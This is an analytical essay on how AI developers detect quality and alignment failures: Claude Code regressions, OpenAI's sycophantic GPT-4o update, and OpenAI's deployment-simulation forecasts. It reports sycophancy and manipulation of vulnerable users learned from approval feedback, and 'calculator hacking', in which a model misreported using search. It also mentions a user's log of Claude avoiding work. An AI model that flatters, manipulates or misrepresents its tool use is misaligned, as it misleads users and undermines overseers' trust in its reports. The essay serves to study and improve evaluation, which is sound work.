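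Noise alone can hide a drop in quality. Suppose that Sonnet 4 normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 70% of those sent to the wrong servers. With 0.8% of questions misrouted, average accuracy falls by 0.008 × 10 = 0.08 percentage points. At 16%, the share in the worst hour, it falls by 1.6 points. A test of 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points, so even the larger drop would look like ordinary variation.

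The next table gives the number of questions needed to detect each fall, with the usual conventions.

| Replies measured | Fall in accuracy | Questions for each version |
|---|---|---|
| All replies, 0.8% misrouted | 0.08 points | 3.9 million |
| All replies, 16% misrouted | 1.6 points | 10,000 |
| Misrouted replies alone | 10 points | 290 |

The number of questions needed to see a fault in the average grows roughly with the inverse square of the share of requests it affects. If a fault affects a tenth as many requests, the team needs about a hundred times as many questions.

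Breaking the results down by server pool avoids this dilution, but only if the test uses the right prompts. The long-context servers may have handled long prompts well, so testing them with long prompts could have missed the problem. A test that sent 500 short prompts through the normal router would have put only about four of them on the wrong servers. To measure the full 10-point difference, the team has to send short prompts directly to the long-context servers, a combination nobody meant to use. It could instead record which pool answers each live request and grade a sample of replies by pool and prompt length. The simplest check would have been to count the short prompts reaching the long-context servers and trigger an alarm if the count rose.

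Anthropic does not say whether the load-balancing change went through a canary. In this example, a canary would probably have missed the problem. About 0.8% of the control group's requests were already going to the wrong servers, so the two groups would have differed by about 1.5 points at worst.

The three faults also overlapped, and finding one did not explain all the complaints. The first disclosure, which Willison quotes, covered 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1, and its dates match those of the corrupted tokens. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, engineers had resolved two problems by 9 September but were still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later they added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

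### Limits on reading users' conversations

Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when staff can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledges that these rules kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

Feedback gives them conversations to examine. During the complaints of 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny to a user who had supplied the identifiers of five conversations. Cherny read them all, checked their recorded settings and proposed a cause the same day, which is much faster than any benchmark. But people submit conversations because something went wrong, so these conversations can help explain a fault but can't show how common it is.

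User complaints also come mostly from people who were watching the assistant work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who points out that a person working with the assistant can notice a drop in quality and adjust, while an automated process may carry a mistake through several more tasks before anyone notices.

Some measurements do not require anyone to read a conversation. Software can count replies that contain characters from an unexpected alphabet, tool calls that fail, or times a user stops the assistant halfway. A team can collect these counts for every user, compare them by server and version, and ask for permission to read conversations only where a count has changed.

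### Trading reasoning for speed

The 2026 problems arose in Claude Code itself, while the model servers worked normally. Claude Code lets users choose how much the model reasons before it acts. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's subscription allowance. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and told users in a pop-up.

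Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. After five weeks the company restored the higher default and called the decision to lower it "the wrong tradeoff".

The evaluations had detected this loss, but Anthropic thought it small and accepted it. An average may have made it look smaller than it was for the users who complained. Suppose nine tasks in ten need little reasoning and are unaffected, while the success rate on the hard tenth falls by 15 percentage points. The average falls by 1.5 points, but someone who uses the assistant only for hard tasks sees the full 15-point drop. A team choosing a default should therefore look at results by difficulty, and at which users do the difficult work.

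Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports widespread speculation among users that Anthropic changed the default because it was short of computing capacity. Cherny attributed the change to user complaints about how many tokens each task consumed, and a spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic's API had recently been available 98.95% of the time. That figure is consistent with a shortage but does not show why the company changed the default.

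Anthropic's April report also states that the company never intentionally degrades its models. That is true only if "models" excludes their settings, since Anthropic's tests had found that the new default setting made the model slightly less capable.

### A line in the system prompt

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. Before its release, engineers added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. They tested the prompt for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations they ran.

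During its wider investigation after the release, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line at once. The company does not report a margin of error or the number of evaluations it ran. Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some apparent drops by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

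A loss of this size is easy to miss. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, detecting a fall to 77% takes about 2,900 tasks for each version of the prompt. Running the same tasks with both versions, as in a shadow test, reduces that number, but a few hundred may still be too few.

InfoQ also describes a Reddit user who still found instructions telling Claude to be brief after Anthropic had withdrawn the line, and who got better results with a script that counteracted them. InfoQ takes the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the phrases the user quoted are not the ones Anthropic had withdrawn, so they may have come from other parts of the prompt. One person's impression cannot show which instruction lowered quality, or whether any did.

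### The bug that two experiments hid

While Claude Code works on a task, it normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for previous edits are available at each step. The servers clear a conversation from their prefix cache after a period of inactivity. When a user returns to a long session after an hour, the servers must process the whole conversation again, which is slow and uses a noticeable part of the user's allowance. On 26 March, Anthropic made a change intended to reduce both the delay and the usage. Claude Code was meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, and then keep new reasoning as usual.

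Because of a bug, it also deleted reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, a new turn began and even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept editing with less and less record of why it had started, so it repeated itself, forgot decisions and chose odd tools. After each deletion, the conversation also no longer matched the cached copy, so the servers had to reprocess more of it. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about allowances running out too fast.

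The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but some users who discussed its report on Hacker News disagreed. One described planning a task with Claude, leaving it to work, switching to another project and often returning more than an hour later. A test that runs each task from start to finish would never trigger the bug, because the session is never left idle.

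Two unrelated experiments made the bug difficult to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic and concerned how servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions. Many staff were also using a version of Claude Code built for testing new features. Even engineers who installed the customers' version could miss the bug, because the display experiment was active there too. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

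Companies often run several experiments at once, and random assignment usually keeps them from biasing one another because it spreads each experiment's users evenly across the groups of the others. The results can still mislead when one change alters the effect of another. Suppose the deletion bug on its own would lower the success rate of resumed sessions by 10 percentage points, but 90% of those sessions also have a display change that suppresses the bug. An A/B test of the deletion feature would show a loss of only 1 point. If the company later withdrew the display change, the loss would grow to 10 points even though nobody had changed the faulty code.

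No team can test every combination of changes, because just ten changes that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. But a team can record which experiments were active in each session and reproduce a complaint with the same set. For this bug, the team could also have monitored the cache. The change was meant to make resumed sessions cheaper, so a natural check would have been to compare processing costs in resumed sessions with and without the change. If Anthropic is right about the allowances, that comparison would have shown costs going up.

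Anthropic later tried its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the other relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the engineers already knew the change was bad. A useful reviewer must also avoid flagging most good changes, and Anthropic does not report a false alarm rate.

### An audit of the session logs

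Users had meanwhile produced their own evidence. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files from four software projects, covering 30 January to 1 April 2026. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit with the same totals, which became the best-known complaint of the period. Claude wrote the analysis from the logs.

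| Period in 2026 | Files read for each edit | Edits to a file that Claude had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These are good measures of an agent's behaviour because software can count them without judging whether any reply was correct, and because they describe a specific change, from studying the code first to editing it straight away. Anthropic's report supports the general complaint that Claude Code became worse in March, and that its default settings reduced how much the model reasoned. The report also explains the forgetfulness, but the deletion bug behind it appeared only six days before the logs end, so the bug can account for little of what the audit measured.

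The dates make the two accounts hard to match. The number of files read for each edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change in Anthropic's report. The audit's estimate of reasoning length also fell early, from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after 12 March, with the lower default in place, so the audit shows no further fall from the change that Anthropic says reduced reasoning. These users may have chosen their own setting, or the estimate may be poor. I think InfoQ is too generous in concluding that the symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes.

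A fourth cause fits the dates better. According to Nolan, Cherny said that in early February Opus 4.6 had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason at each turn. The effort setting was high throughout the five transcripts that bcherny read, but Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented a version number, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user in the same discussion said this brought a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the transcripts soon reported more bad results. The April report does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

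The five transcripts suggest that how often a model makes things up may depend on how much it reasons in a given turn. They can't establish this, since there are only five and they were chosen because of a complaint. A team that measures how often a model makes things up should record the amount of reasoning with each reply. Otherwise it could mistake a change in that amount for a change in the model's honesty.

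Some of the audit's other claims are weak. It links the decline to a change in early March that gradually hid Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that the change affected only what users could see, and the audit's own figures support him, because most of the estimated decline came before the change began.

The audit also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning at busy hours, but the increase in hourly variation behind this claim came from two early-morning hours with only 13 and 50 records. In the later period, the typical reasoning record was 8.8 times as long in the hour with the longest records as in the hour with the shortest, compared with 2.6 times before. Without those two early-morning hours, the ratio is again 2.6.

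The user's script counted 173 attempts by Claude to stop work early or avoid responsibility after 8 March, and none before. The user wrote the script in response to those incidents, so the earlier zero means little. The audit's eightyfold increase in requests to the model is also unreliable. Each user prompt needs at least one request, but the February logs contain 5,608 prompts and only 1,498 requests, so they appear to be incomplete. In March, the user was also running five or ten simultaneous sessions, and sometimes more, up from between one and three. Harder or more varied work could explain part of the rise in interruptions too.

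### Whether the remedies worked

In September 2025, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and continuous quality tests on "true production systems". It also promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. The problems of 2026 were the first public test of these promises, with mixed results. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and model servers were unaffected. Continuous tests of those servers should make that possible, but Anthropic does not say how it knew. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the faults in Claude Code. A commenter on Anthropic's report asked why the tests promised in September had not caught them. The most likely reason is that tests of the model servers do not pass through Claude Code, which has its own prompt, settings and handling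 of idle sessions.

The April report lists more measures. Anthropic will have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, and will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It will gradually roll out changes that might make Claude less capable, with soak periods in which a change runs for a while before the rollout continues. Anthropic had already completed some items when the report appeared, including a tool that makes prompt changes easier to review and written guidance to apply model-specific instructions only to the intended model. Anthropic had already described using canaries in 2025, so its new promise of gradual rollouts for this kind of change suggests that it had been less cautious with prompts and default settings than with the serving software.

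Four days after the word limits were released, broader evaluations found a loss that weeks of narrower testing had missed, and Anthropic withdrew the limits. This is some evidence that the broader evaluations are useful, but the team was already investigating complaints and so was looking harder than usual. LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, of the software consultancy Digiterre, who welcomed the report but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. There is little public evidence that Anthropic has since kept its April promises. The company set no targets that would let outsiders judge, such as a maximum time to detect a fault or a minimum length for a soak period.

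Outsiders can try to measure the results instead. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day directly through Claude Code, so its results reflect the default settings and the system prompt as well as the model. To be statistically significant, a change in the success rate has to be about 13.8 points with one day's results, 4.8 with a week's, and 2.3 with four weeks' (1,400 tasks). The word limits were in service for four days, enough for about 200 tasks. The threshold would then be roughly 7 points, so the tracker would have missed a 3-point loss. It would also miss the deletion bug at any sample size, unless its operators left some sessions idle for an hour before resuming them.

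## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update: a live test that users passed and the model should have failed

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in Claude partly because their signals were too weak. OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025, when a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well in a live test. The company released it to everyone, but three days later began withdrawing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

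OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

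### The checks before release

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April model went through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Spot checks by expert testers | How the model feels to use | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
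| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users | Good enough to proceed |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, usage | Users liked it |

OpenAI didn't track sycophancy in any of the evaluations it used to decide on a release, although its published rules for its models discouraged it. The risk was already well known. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had found the behaviour in several AI assistants and attributed it partly to human ratings that favoured it. OpenAI had tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to follow progress than to block a release.

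### Why the live test misled

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions with some users. They preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Those are reasonable signs of a useful product, but flattery can produce them too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants rated a sycophantic model's replies more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The replies also left participants less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

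Ratings from a real service show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average where users had apparently acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, but above average where they had apparently adopted a false belief, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. The ratings covered whole conversations, and the study could not show how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

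People do not always prefer agreement, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. This gap of 8.6 percentage points widened to 23.4 when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In a collection designed to study diverse values across five countries, people responding to such claims chose the less agreeable reply slightly more often. ChatGPT's ratings are closer to Chatbot Arena's, since ChatGPT users also rate replies to their own messages.

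Even a modest preference for flattery can mislead an A/B test. Suppose that a version's approval score is

A = u + f

where u is the approval it earns by being useful and f is the approval it earns by flattery. If u falls by 1 percentage point and f rises by 3, A rises by 2 and the worse version wins. Starting from 80% approval, the team needs about 6,000 ratings per group to detect that rise.

Testing several candidates and keeping the most popular one makes this worse. If u and f vary independently and by the same amount among the candidates, on average half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate will come from flattery.

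Unlike interference and noise, this failure would have persisted even with perfect random assignment, separate servers and a huge sample, because the test would still have measured approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first account of the incident, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer test might have helped if users had tired of the praise, but it could also have favoured HH more strongly if flattery made people depend on the model.

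### A signal shared by training and testing

The April update also introduced a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it more firmly, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

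OpenAI therefore lists the same kind of rating both as a training reward and as a measure in its A/B tests. OpenAI does not connect the two, but it is reasonable to infer that the A/B test was not an independent check on the training. If the model had learned to earn thumbs-up by flattering people, its ratings in the test could rise even if its answers had not improved.

This inference is limited because OpenAI has not published how much each measure counted, and the test also used side-by-side choices and usage, which OpenAI's account does not list as training rewards. Removing the ratings from training would not have fixed the test, because choosing the most popular candidate can favour flattery even if training does not reward high ratings.

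Training on approval can also cause harm that doesn't show up in an average. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. If the same share of real users were vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 replies would include only about 20 to them.

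### The testers who objected

OpenAI says its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing before release, though some were concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B result, a decision it later called wrong.

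Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake of the episode. The decision is easier to understand from inside a company. The newsletter Interconnects notes that odd behaviour is common in new models and hard to pin down, so relying on personal impressions feels risky. If testers object to most releases, an objection alone is weak evidence of a serious problem.

OpenAI could have tested the objection by measuring how often the model was sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked what they should do. If a new version doubled that rate to 18%, a team could detect the change with about 220 conversations from each version, few enough for people to read. Sycophancy is common enough for a small test, whereas detecting rare deception may require hundreds of thousands of replies.

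### Measuring flattery without asking who liked it

A live alignment test needs to measure the behaviour itself. In an A/B test, a grader could label a random sample of replies from each version for sycophancy without seeing the users' ratings. The team would set a limit on sycophancy beforehand and not release any version that exceeded it, however popular it was. Without that rule, a high sycophancy score would be one more warning that the team could set aside because users liked the version.

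The grader also has to distinguish flattery from justified agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had their grader judge first whether the user's claim was valid, then whether the reply challenged it. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of 299 examples and 93% of a further 99.

Sampling by topic also matters, because a grader that reads mostly coding questions could miss a serious problem in the conversations where flattery does most harm. Anthropic found that 6% of a million Claude conversations sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, so a random sample of 10,000 would include only about 70 requests for relationship advice. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall.

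The test should also run in the app itself, because apps and APIs also differ in how much they flatter users. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compares how four chat apps and the corresponding APIs responded to the same accounts of personal conflicts. The share of results that counted as sycophantic was higher in the app for ChatGPT (81.6% against 63.6%), Claude (63.8% against 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% against 47.1%), but lower for DeepSeek. The measure also counts gently worded criticism, which inflates the totals, and the study cannot show which feature of the apps caused the differences.

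Memory is one possible cause of sycophancy in everyday use, though each conversation in that study started afresh. OpenAI says memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

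### What live use revealed

Live use exposed the problem within days, after every earlier check had failed to stop the release. Users posted examples of absurd praise, including one in which ChatGPT told someone who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. OpenAI argues that real use helps it notice subtle changes that its evaluations don't yet cover. That is a strong reason to watch a model closely after release, but a weaker reason to release it to everyone within two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even an announced release to 1% of them could have reached 5 million people, who could have compared its responses in public.

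Complaints also come from people who recognise flattery and dislike it. OpenAI does not report that average ratings fell after the full release, so most users may still have liked the new version.

Milder sycophancy lasted longer in live use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. It dated from late March, and OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that more than one recent update had been too sycophantic. OpenAI had not withdrawn GG after a month of live use, even though company leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

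The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, and HH was in service too briefly to account for most of them, but they show why a company should test the version it plans to restore as carefully as the one it is withdrawing.

### What users in a live test are owed

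People in a live test bear the risk of a fault they may not recognise, so they should at least know they are in a test. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little detail. Its account does not mention telling people in the A/B test either. Telling people which version they have could influence their ratings, but a company can keep that hidden while announcing that it is testing a change in the model's personality and letting people leave the test.

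An opt-in phase gives stronger consent, and OpenAI has promised one for some updates. Volunteers can also answer questions about tone, which a thumbs-up doesn't capture. But they are probably more experienced with AI than other users, and perhaps less vulnerable, so it makes sense to then also test the update on a small random group and have a grader check the replies.

When a test goes wrong, users also need the problem corrected quickly. OpenAI changed the system prompt within hours of deciding to act, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that prompts affect a model's behaviour less than further training does. Restoring the old model corrected the problem more completely but took a day.

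Withdrawing a model can hurt people too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that companies should give at least several months' notice before withdrawing a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Applied strictly, that rule would have kept the April update in service. The rule makes more sense for models that people have relied on for months than for a version a few days old. It also gives companies another reason to catch faults early.

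### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to publish the known limitations of each update. Its first account of the incident proposed weighting long-term user satisfaction heavily. That may correct for praise that users soon tire of, but it still measures approval, so it would not reveal harm to someone who is happy with a false belief.

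The GPT-5 system card reports that, on a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. It is encouraging that the offline and live results agree, but the card gives no absolute live rates, so readers cannot tell how much sycophancy remained.

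OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. The card does not say whether the same grader judged the live replies. If it did, training and testing would again use the same signal. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the reduction in obvious flattery but warns that such training may eventually teach models to flatter in ways people do not notice. A company can guard against this by keeping a second grader out of training and having people regularly check its labels.

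Anthropic also used invented conversations about relationships to train newer models to be less sycophantic. It then tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. The test was deliberately difficult, so it does not show how often users encounter flattery. Anthropic also cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

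OpenAI's live tests now cover some harms that approval ratings would miss. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for OpenAI's August update, reports that in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But live experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the simulated and live results differed.

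This is better evidence than thumbs-up ratings because the live experiments examined the replies. But the card gives no sample sizes or live rates for those experiments. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. An experiment would need about 52,000 users in each group to detect a 50% increase in a rate that low, so a small one could easily miss a real increase. The card's table of contents also lists no section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell from the card whether the fault that OpenAI promised to track had become more or less common.

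## OpenAI's replay of past conversations to forecast an unreleased model's behaviour

OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 exposed users to a flattering model before anyone had measured its flattery. The company's version of replay, called deployment simulation, can forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave without showing any user its replies.

Forecasting an unreleased model's behaviour requires ordinary conversations. Many of OpenAI's older safety tests use difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable replies to 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, but graders found harassment in only 63 of every 100,000 replies it gave to ChatGPT users. Difficult prompts help developers find weaknesses, but the failure rate on them does not show how often users will encounter the problem.

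OpenAI's researchers published an early version of this method, called production evaluations, in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), they could use it to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would become much more common with a new model. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a later version and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. Anthropic has a similar test for flattery but does not use it to forecast an overall rate.

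### From old conversations to a forecast

Deployment simulation has five steps.

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the one that serves users.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
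4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, settles on a grader for each and then freezes the graders. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecasts.

If a grader flags 24 of 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. If it flags none, a forecast of zero would be too confident, so the team calculates the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies and N the total. With no flagged replies in 200,000, this gives 0.25 per 100,000.

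The last step is unusual for a safety test because later events can prove a forecast wrong, unlike the scores that most such tests produce.

Each simulation covers only one reply, so, like a shadow deployment, it can miss faults that develop gradually. But in preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

To protect users' privacy, software first removes account identifiers and other identifying details from the conversations, and the researchers publish only totals. They exclude Temporary Chats and conversations from people who don't let OpenAI use their data. People may well choose Temporary Chats for their most sensitive questions, so the forecasts could be less accurate for subjects such as mental health. Removing identifying details can also cause errors. When GPT-5.5 appeared to invent more facts than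 its predecessor, OpenAI suspected that the missing details had caused false alarms.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, including sexual content, encouragement of delusions, invented facts and lies about tools. GPT-5 graded the replies.

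OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used results on the difficult prompts, which cover only nine categories of disallowed content. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model.

| Question | Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of changes of at least 1.5 times, over three releases | 12 of 13 correct | Difficult prompts: 7 of 13 |
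| Direction of smaller changes, over three releases | 8 of 14 correct | Difficult prompts: 9 of 14 |
| More accurate rate for GPT-5.4 | 6 of 9 categories | Difficult prompts: 3 of 9 |
| More accurate rate for GPT-5.4 | 11 of 20 categories | No change: 9 of 20 |

The simulation's 12 out of 13 is the strongest result, but its lead over the difficult prompts depends heavily on one category, extremism. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in that category, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not show a change in either direction. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. The simulation had no advantage on smaller changes, where both methods did little better than chance.

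The simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming no change. The researchers had planned to compare the two methods using a score that penalises a forecast for assigning a low probability to the observed number of cases. The simulation scored slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two thirds of the time. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the median error was a factor of about 1.5 with either method.

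Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Looking only at those categories favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that much in them, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be. The simulation was more accurate in only three of the other nine. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates across three releases. But some categories are far more common than others (GPT-5.4 invented facts about 90 times as often as it gave unsafe replies about self-harm), so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation.

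Still, a simulation can predict a change in behaviour, unlike a forecast that assumes no change. Lies about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, and the simulation had forecast 198. A developer who saw that forecast before release could have investigated and perhaps delayed the model.

In this study, however, the second set of forecasts came too late to influence the release. OpenAI registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and registered the second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the team could not have fitted those forecasts to the results. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either simpler method (p = 0.64 against no change and 0.13 against difficult prompts).

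The April forecasts did better, with p-values of 0.20 and 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their analysis. One made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and the other was a miscopied rate for invented facts. Correcting them raised the p-values to 0.66 and 0.047. The researchers deserve credit for publishing corrections that weakened their case. But because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes, the p-value of 0.047 is only weak evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better than difficult prompts do.

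### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, where a model earns reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases.

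Auditing the simulated conversations would have revealed the fault before release. The researchers established this afterwards by having GPT-5.1 answer conversations from GPT-5's time in service. The old conversations did not need to contain the fault, because the new model produced it when answering ordinary questions. This is an advantage over a test set, whose writers have to think of a fault before they can test for it. But this is only one case, and the fault was fairly common.

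The audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that no unknown kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. A kind of misalignment that occurred at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion therefore depends on the audit detecting every kind that appears at least ten times, which the researchers assumed but did not test directly.

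Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast. GPT-5.2 did it 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. A developer relying on the forecast would have believed the fault had nearly vanished when it had tripled.

### Why the largest errors occurred

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the test environment differs from the real service. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own recorded conversations again. The model and the users' requests were the same, so any difference from GPT-5.4's rates in the real service came from the test environment or from chance. They then compared these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of using older conversations.

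The largest errors came mainly from the test environment. If it had matched the real service perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software than the real service used, and they say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to the difference because it depends on how a model uses its browser.

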